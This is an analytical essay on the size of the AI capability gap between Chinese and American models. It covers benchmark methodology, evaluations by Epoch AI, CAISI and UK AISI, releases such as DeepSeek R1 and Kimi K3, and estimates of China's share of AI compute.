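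The index is also limited by the tests it uses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, warns that the method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. A test also can't show which models are better once they score close to 100%. Epoch deals with this by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

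A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to replace the single score with four separate skills. CAISI's rating is open to the same objection, because if Chinese developers are relatively strong in mathematics and relatively weak in cybersecurity, the size of the overall gap depends on how many tests of each kind the rating includes.

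To convert scores into a lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. On the last day of 2025, for instance, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the highest Chinese score, 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8, so the lag is counted from the day before o3's release in April, which makes it eight and a half months. Epoch repeated this calculation for every day since 2023 to get its average of seven months and range of four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4.

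A daily average like this tends to be longer than a lag measured when a new Chinese model comes out. Suppose a Chinese developer matches a six-month-old American model and no Chinese company improves on it for four months. The lag grows by a day each day until it reaches ten months, and averages eight months. CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from comparing a new release with the American record, so it includes none of this waiting.

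### Public tests and held-out tests

Many benchmarks are public, which creates two problems. The questions or their answers can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and the model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Developers can also train for the kinds of questions that well-known tests contain, without using the questions themselves. In both cases the score rises more than the model's general ability does.

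In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 34 percentage points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, the two held-out tests. On six of the seven other tests, the lead was between zero and seven points. The widest gap, 39 points, was on the seventh, CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose cybersecurity problems come from a public teaching platform, though DeepSeek's score there is an estimate from only some of the problems. The contrast between the held-out tests and the six with small gaps looks like strong evidence of contamination or training for the test, but the large gap on public problems complicates that interpretation.

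Part of the pattern comes from saturation. Both models scored at least 96% on every mathematics test, so those tests had almost no room to show a gap. Saturation can't explain the small gap on FrontierScience, where GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek's model 74%. The three tests with wide gaps may measure skills in which DeepSeek's model is weaker, such as working through a long programming task or solving an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

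Other evidence also suggests that public tests overstate how well Chinese models perform. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run WeirdML, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The trend over time was similar on both, so public tests were still informative. The analysis also noted that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often protect their questions by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it rented itself, with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond.

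Chinese developers have a commercial reason to look as close to the frontier as possible. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models for Interconnects, presumes that leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do. But he calls it naive to attribute their results to this focus alone, because the models are strong.

### Who chooses the tests

Even without contamination, a developer can make its model look better by choosing which test results to publish. DeepSeek's technical report included none of the three benchmarks with wide gaps. CAISI calculated that, on the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. On CAISI's own selection of tests, V4 Pro was eight months behind.

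DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", in a passage of its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The company said that the model, at its highest effort, did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The release dates roughly support the estimate, since the models that V4 Pro beat were four to five months old and the ones it failed to match were about two months old. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the estimate as broadly consistent with a lag of seven months. A company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, and the top of DeepSeek's range is only two months below CAISI's figure.

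Independent testers also have to decide how much each test counts. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight and divided each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. If we apply that rule to the nine tests alone, the cybersecurity test and the abstract puzzles would each count for a fifth of the rating, and PortBench for a tenth. DeepSeek did worst on these three tests, which would together make up half the rating, while each mathematics test would count for only a fifteenth. This weighting is defensible, since three similar mathematics contests shouldn't outweigh everything else, but weights that favored mathematics and science would have produced a smaller gap.

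The Artificial Analysis index weights its tests differently again. scaling01 calculated that tests of AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of it, and argued that it measures everyday usefulness better than it measures general capability. The choice of index can make a large difference to the estimated gap. scaling01 estimated that when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was under two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and more than four months behind on the ECI.

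### Effort, prompts and token budgets

A model's score also depends on how long the tester lets it work. Current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and on programming tasks they run commands, read the results and try again. Testers measure this work in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed each model a million tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half a million on SWE-bench Verified. Each token a model wrote counted fully toward the limit, while each token it read counted as only a small fraction of one.

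Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in published software, show how much the setup can matter. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and listed 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude 79%, so a near tie became a five-point gap. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, token budgets and the software that lets a model use tools. But V4 Pro's score fell by almost seven points and Claude's by less than two. A fixed token budget may hurt V4 Pro more because it needs more tokens to finish a task, though neither set of results proves that.

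A fixed token budget is fair for comparing how efficiently models reason, but it doesn't account for differences in token prices. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with a similar overall rating, on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare. DeepSeek might therefore compare more favorably if every model were given the same amount of money rather than the same number of tokens.

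Small changes in the wording of instructions also affect scores. When CAISI evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it used the developer's own instructions for the mathematics tests because scores were 5 to 10% lower without them. In the same evaluation, CAISI tested the leading American models with some of their safety filters off, to measure the most they could do. The public would have got less help from these models, particularly on cybersecurity, so the gap in what people could use was probably smaller than the measured one.

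### Release dates and ties

Two testers who agree on the scores can still report different lags, because new models rarely match an old one exactly and the testers must decide what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models between January and May 2026, when the best open-weight models were all Chinese. It first counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin, and found an average lag of four months. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

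Epoch also recalculates its scores as new results come in. By May 2026 it had raised its score for DeepSeek-V3.2, released the previous December, from 144.6 to 146.5, and its score for o3 from 146.8 to 147.3. Neither model had changed, but their scores were now less than a point apart, so V3.2 would count as having caught up with o3 under the one-point rule. The lag at the end of 2025 would then be months shorter than the original eight and a half months.

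Fitting a trend line to each country's models avoids some of these jumps, because the lag is then the horizontal distance between two smooth lines instead of the time between two particular releases. CAISI fits its lines to the models that set a new record for their country, starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. But a smooth line is slow to reflect a real break in the trend, so a country's best new model has little effect on it until other models perform similarly.

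The choice of date can matter more than the choice of rule. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but didn't release it until April 2025. Epoch uses the release date, which is sensible because outsiders couldn't test the model earlier and OpenAI may have improved it before releasing it. Someone more interested in what American laboratories could do in private would use the announcement date, which adds four months to any lag that begins with o3.

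### Can we trust the government's test?

CAISI's result is open to suspicion, partly because outsiders can't check all of it. PortBench is secret, and when the evaluation came out, CAISI had published only a short description of the benchmark and promised a longer one. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether its tasks were reasonable or happened to suit American models. But publishing the tasks would remove the test's protection against contamination.

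CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on chips for China. A wide gap makes those controls look successful. The department's interest isn't entirely one-sided, since officials who want stricter controls could cite a narrow gap. Still, the US government is competing with China, so it isn't a neutral judge of how the competition is going.

CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. If so, it can't have run dozens of tests and kept only the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. This answers the charge of selecting results but not the charge of designing a test that favors one side, since CAISI could have guessed which fields would be hard for Chinese models. The set also changes between evaluations. In its July results for GLM-5.2, CAISI added a cybersecurity test, ExploitBench, and dropped the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

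CAISI's finding is worth taking seriously mainly because it doesn't rest on CAISI's own tests alone. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private organization, wrote the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 on them by almost as much as on PortBench. Epoch used a different method and mostly different tests, and found an average lag of seven months. DeepSeek, which has an interest in reporting a smaller gap, put itself three to six months behind. A lag of four to eight months at the time of V4 Pro's release fits all of these results better than either two months or near parity.

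## Has the gap been closing, and how wide is it now?

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than they were in early 2024, when the best of them trailed by more than a year. Much of the gain came with a single model, DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025. Since then, China has kept gaining on some measures but only kept pace on others. Estimates made in autumn 2026 put the lag at about two to seven months.

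### What DeepSeek R1 showed

No Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, so the lag grew each month until then. At the end of that year China still looked far behind. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. In it, DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is only level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old by then.

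Less than a month later, on January 20, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used another Artificial Analysis index, built for comparing models over time, and found that R1 was 130 days behind at its release. That is exactly the number of days between the releases of o1-preview and R1. A lag of just over four months is about the smallest that Epoch AI has found for Chinese models since 2023.

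DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company could learn a new method very quickly. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects points out that DeepSeek had a reasoning model before many American companies did. But many people concluded that China had caught up, and stock markets fell around the world.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, lists several reasons for the overreaction to DeepSeek's R1. People compared the roughly $6 million DeepSeek spent on computing to train V3 with the entire budgets of American laboratories. DeepSeek's free app showed R1's reasoning, which was new to most users and made the model seem better than it was. R1 also came out when training a model to reason was still cheap, and just before a run of American releases, when the gap was temporarily small.

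The lag fell from almost ten months with V3 to just over four with R1, less than four weeks later, but it was a mistake to extrapolate from that drop, which would have put China ahead by the middle of February. When R1 came out, it was still behind OpenAI's full o1 model, released the month before. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.3 and o1 at 142.7. DeepSeek's update of R1 in May added 2.4 points. By August, American developers had added more than seven, with GPT-5 at 150.

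### Has China gained ground since R1?

Since 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute has tested how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. Through most of 2025, it found leading open-weight models six to ten months behind the best closed ones. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag had fallen to between four and seven months by July 2026. The institute tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes many steps, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older.

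DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse in the simulation than the headline range suggests. It fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the leaders in cybersecurity even at release. UK AISI also warned against assuming that the narrower gap will last. The American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out in or before February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen, and we can't tell from its results how soon Chinese models will make similar jumps.

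CAISI's estimates have also come down. In April 2026, it put V4 Pro eight months behind. It later found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. But two models from different companies aren't enough to show a trend, and CAISI changed some of its tests between the two evaluations.

On Epoch AI's index, which covers a wider range of abilities, open-weight models have not gained ground. In October 2025 Epoch found that they trailed by an average of three months, or about seven points. For the first five months of 2026 it found an average lag of four months, or eight points. That difference is too small to show that the gap grew.

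| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 9.8 months, December 2024 | 3.4 months, June 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 4.3 months, January 2025 | 2.1 months, November 2026 |
| Cyberattack tests (UK AISI) | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, mid-2026 |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | 8 months, April 2026 | 6 months, June 2026 |
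| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | 3 months, October 2025 | 4 months, January–May 2026 |

The starting date explains some of the disagreement. A series shows a large improvement if it begins with V3 in December 2024, but only a modest one if it begins with R1 a month later. Most of these series also compare open models with closed ones, and the best open models have not always been Chinese. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, closer than any Chinese model he lists until November 2026.

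The growth rates scaling01 calculated for individual companies suggest that Chinese developers are roughly keeping pace. Z.ai gained 16.2 ECI points a year and Moonshot 13.8, while OpenAI gained 14.3. Anthropic gained 25, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate. Z.ai was therefore catching up with OpenAI, but both Chinese companies were falling further behind Anthropic.

The research firm SemiAnalysis makes a stronger case that the gap is closing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into the eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, which began in late 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed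 GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time roughly halves with each era.

Three eras are very few to draw a trend from, and in the first, an American company, Meta, closed the gap. The calculation also measures how long followers took to match the first model of each era, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new ones, on average every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the era of agents. Followers who took 8.5 months to match o1-preview were about two releases behind by then, while those who took five or six months in the era of agents were about three behind.

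### Bloomberg's shrinking percentage

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, reports the sharpest narrowing. It put Chinese models an average of 10% to 15% behind US models on leading benchmarks over the year to mid-2026, 9% behind in May and 6% behind in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on October 9 that the gap had fallen to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

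The fall probably reflects real progress, but the percentage can shrink even when the difference in ability doesn't. Suppose the American model scores 60% on a test and the Chinese model 51%, a shortfall of 15%. Both then improve, to 97% and 94%, a shortfall of 3%. The shortfall is smaller because both scores are now close to 100%, but the American model's odds of solving a task have risen from 1.4 times the Chinese model's to about twice.

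The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes the gap as collapsing from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. But the 2.7% is a share of an Arena rating, not a number of percentage points, so subtracting one figure from the other isn't meaningful.

The state-owned China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University. He says China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and that the gap then narrowed to two or three months. His recent figure is close to the lowest American estimates. His earlier one is about twice the longest lag Epoch has measured since 2023, so it makes China's progress look faster than it was.

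### What Kimi K3 showed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, the largest open-weight model until then. It ranked first on Arena's coding board, where people vote on web pages built by models, and third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that helps researchers build the next model.

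The reaction resembled the one to R1. Google's shares fell 4.4% in a day, and the news site Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead". According to thezvi, who collected these examples, Axios based the claim on the Arena ranking alone.

K3's results on broader tests were less impressive. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. scaling01 combined the results available in the first days into an unofficial ECI score of 155.5, with a plausible range from 153.9 to 158.2. As thezvi notes, that score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models in July 2026, so it gave no sign that Chinese progress had sped up.

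K3 did particularly badly in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the announcement. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most severe level of attack on 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 reached it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the American models averaged 28.5, though K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. As in CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their usual safeguards.

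In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that K3 was released ten weeks after that estimate, and treated the release as a sign of how fast Chinese models were advancing. But K3's coding results were weak evidence of its cyber capabilities, and Amodei's estimate looked quite reasonable once the two institutes had tested those capabilities.

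Lambert drew a bolder conclusion from K3, judging that the gap had narrowed from 6–9 months to 3–5. He also argued that K3 was a different kind of achievement from R1, because DeepSeek had been quick to adopt one new idea, whereas Moonshot had improved its data, model design and training methods at once, with far less money than its American rivals. Moonshot says that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that if Chinese laboratories really are more efficient, they could build on that advantage, and K3 should make people think it more likely that China will take the lead outright. Lambert has built open models and wants them to succeed, but he expects American companies to stay in front.

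His argument depends on whether Moonshot's efficiency is growing faster than that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't publish comparable figures. He concedes that some of Moonshot's efficiency growth probably comes from fast-following. Some of K3's improvement also comes from its size. thezvi, who estimated that K3 trailed by six months, expects it to be a while before Moonshot can scale up that much again.

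By mid-September, K3 had already dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### The readings from autumn 2026

Moonshot launched the improved Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at the time. A month later K3.1 Pro had 47 points on the same index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Yet on December 3 Raschka used data from the same firm to calculate that K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind.

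The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one is a time lag and the other is a difference in scores. K3.1 Pro has 337 points on the Progress Index, which Raschka used, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level by September 1. Fable 5.2's 31-point lead on the same index doesn't affect the lag.

Artificial Analysis had also rebuilt its main index in early November so that developers could not train on most of the questions, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The new version exposed some weaknesses of Chinese models, such as a tendency to make up facts. K3.1 Pro may therefore have done poorly because Moonshot had tuned it to the old tests, or because the new ones happen to cover what it does badly. Either way, we can't compare its score of 47 with scores from before November, and we can't convert the 18-point gap into months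 without knowing how older American models do on the new tests.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one programming test but fell far behind on another, according to the company's own comparison, which IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5, and 31.5% on Program Bench, against 65%. On Agent Arena, which rates models on how well they handle real users' long tasks, it ranked 13th overall and first among open-weight models.

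The longest recent lag is in cybersecurity. On October 16, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. K3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Moonshot reports that it scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. If that is right, Moonshot went from K3's 32.2% to roughly the July level of the leading American models in three months. By then the American models in Moonshot's comparison scored between 83% and 100%. Moonshot ran its own tests, and its setup may have differed from the two governments', so the true improvement could be smaller.

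The size of the gap also depends on how it is counted. Raschka's 93 days include the month since Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, when the model was 64 days behind. Counting only up to the model's launch on October 23, which makes more sense for comparing countries, gives 52 days. The choice between public and private tests can make a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models* put the lag of open models at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

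In late 2026, China's best model is probably two to three months behind the best American model at everyday programming and office work, and further behind on unfamiliar problems. In cybersecurity, the lag was six or seven months in October and may have narrowed since. Tom's Hardware suggests that the overall gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts chip rental and distillation.

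Forecasts that extend the recent narrowing have a poor record too. Jamie Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the lag of open models on the Artificial Analysis index to predict the day one would reach the frontier. On that day, Raschka found the best open model three months behind.

### Why a month is worth more than it used to be

K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, thezvi writes, "but the months are denser now". American developers make more progress in a month than they did a few years ago, so a lag of the same length means a bigger difference in ability.

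If the frontier advances by r points a year and the follower is g months behind, the difference in ability is roughly

r × g/12.

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals about 8.2 points. Epoch also found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, which implies an earlier rate of about 7.4 points a year, at which the same lag equaled 4.3 points. Chinese developers would have had to cut their lag from 7 months to 3.7 to keep the difference in ability from growing.

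How much a lead in ECI affects test results depends on the test. On WeirdML, where scores rise gently with ability, the ECI formula implies that a 4.3-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 1.4, and an 8.2-point lead by 1.9. On ARC-AGI, where scores rise steeply, the multiples for those leads are 2.5 and 5.6.

The length of the tasks that models can finish is a more intuitive measure. scaling01 estimates that in software engineering this length, measured by how long the work would take a person, doubles about every four months. If the United States is seven months ahead, its models can then handle tasks 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as long as China's can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks about 11 times as long, and if it rose to a year, only 1.5 times as long. In both cases China would still be seven months behind.

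## Does America's lead in computing power protect its lead in models?

The main argument against China overtaking the United States is that American developers have many times more compute than Chinese ones, and the developers with the most compute usually build the best models. The argument is strong, but Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the compute, so factors other than compute must matter too.

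### What compute buys

AI developers use compute to train models, run experiments and serve users. The number of calculations in a training run is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. In many recent models, N is far smaller than the total number of parameters, because each token passes through only a few parts of the model, called experts. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, applied the formula to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion at a time, and it trained on about 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 10²⁵ calculations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time. If it trained on as much text, it needed slightly more than twice as much compute.

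DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters at a time, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Training such a model would take almost eight times as much compute as training Kimi K3 on the same text. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent its entire latest funding round, more than $7 billion, on compute. Zhang relied on minutes of the meeting that neither Liang nor the company has confirmed.

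Developers test designs and data on smaller models before the final training run, which Cunningham estimates may take a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a new model. More compute therefore lets a laboratory try more ideas. It also lets the laboratory test them at a larger scale, which matters because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

Serving users takes compute away from research. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that meeting demand already took up most of his side's compute, while OpenAI and others were pouring theirs into the next generation of models. He estimated that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). The lower figure is consistent with the spending of at least some companies. Epoch AI's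 *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

### "Why America Wins"

The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, turned this argument into a forecast in a post that year called "Why America Wins". It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected those shares to hold through 2027.

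The group predicted that China would trail by only three to six months through 2028, despite America's five-to-one advantage in compute, because models come from individual projects rather than whole countries. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China begins to pool its compute in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's total into one national project. The leading American project has 15–20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much, because the rest of America's compute stays split among rival companies and other uses.

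The group chose assumptions meant to favor China, namely that the United States would keep enforcing its export controls badly and that China would pool its chips quickly and almost completely.

For the years after that, the forecast depends on the controls. If they stay weak, the American lead shrinks to nearly nothing by 2030, as China starts to make large numbers of its own chips. If the United States enforces them strictly, it has a strong lead in 2027 and keeps it beyond 2035. The group also expected AI to begin speeding up its own development dramatically in 2027 or 2028. The group conceded that China will be in a strong position if that happens only in the 2030s.

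Some readers objected that China could make up for its lack of chips with more researchers. The group replied that compute limits how fast researchers can test ideas. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best people in the field, would speed up progress only 25-fold. It concluded that two to four times as many researchers would barely help China.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the 25-fold figure. If the benefit of extra researchers diminishes at a constant rate, a 25-fold gain from 1,000 times as many researchers implies that doubling their number would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it about 1.9 times as fast. With equal compute, a country progressing 1.4 times as fast would soon take the lead. The group's argument therefore requires a large difference in compute, as well as compute being a limit on research.

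### How much of the world's compute does China have?

Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2024 | Advanced chips suitable for AI | 15% |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of known clusters of AI chips | 15% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
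| ChinaTalk, 2026 | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, and chips rented abroad | About 14% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% |

The most detailed count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, puts China's computing power at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the world's at about 20 million. About 460,000 of China's total comes from legal purchases of foreign chips, 450,000 from smuggling and 900,000 from Chinese chipmakers. The other million or so comes from chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. China's total could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute, because nobody outside the trade knows how much China smuggles or rents.

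ChinaTalk's breakdown helps reconcile the estimates. Without the rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the total, close to the newest estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If we count only legal imports and chips from Huawei, the largest Chinese chipmaker, the share falls to about 6%, close to Epoch's figure for chips that Chinese companies own.

China's share of compute also depends on the unit used to measure it. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, China has about 5% of the world's AI compute by performance but about 11% by electricity use, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

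Epoch estimated in October that the United States had 72% of the compute, about seven times China's share. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at about 16 to one. That ratio would fit a Chinese share of 4% to 5%, the range in estimates that leave out smuggled and rented chips. Rented chips should count when judging what Chinese laboratories can do, since a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is no worse than one trained in Beijing.

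The AI Futures Project was therefore about right on the American share and perhaps overestimated China's. It cited reports that Chinese companies were spending a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and estimated that export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. On those figures, American companies would have been adding over six times as much compute as Chinese ones, so a five-to-one advantage should have grown.

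China may regain some of its lost share of computing power. Europe 2031 cites forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project that forecasts a rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031, measured by electricity use. Europe 2031 itself forecasts a share of just under 70% for the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. On these forecasts, compute gives little reason to expect the near parity in 2030 that the AI Futures Project thought weak controls would bring.

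### Has China pooled its compute?

China is building a national computing network, but it has not started a unified national AI project. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a state platform that links computing centers in 31 provincial-level regions and sells their services to more than 10,000 companies. Officials want computing to become a basic service, as easy to use as a light switch, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

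The network is partly a response to waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that local governments rushed to build data centers, often without regard for demand. Many state-owned companies and government agencies also run their own computers instead of renting from cloud companies. Schaefer cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's rate of cloud use is about 28%, compared with about 60% in the United States. Scarce AI chips are therefore scattered among many small data centers, which use them less efficiently than the big cloud companies would. Sending work to idle machines would give China more useful compute without more chips. But it would spread that compute among thousands of customers, while the AI Futures Project imagined one customer taking most of it.

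Developers also can't simply combine chips from different Chinese makers into one training cluster, Cunningham notes, though they can give the chips separate jobs. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and each maker's chips use different software, connections and number formats. Even a large Chinese site is small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% as much as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. A project with 10% of the world's compute, by ChinaTalk's count, would need about 25 such sites.

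Beijing may spend much more on computing power. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported a draft plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years and link the country's scattered data centers by 2028. The government has not confirmed the plan, according to *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu 2026). The plan comes to $59 billion a year, while American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion on AI in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Chinese figure excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and building costs less in China.

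Experts disagree about whether Beijing wants a national project. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI widely and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the state builds computing centers and funds research while companies turn breakthroughs into products, and that the Communist Party sees this system as a path to AGI as well.

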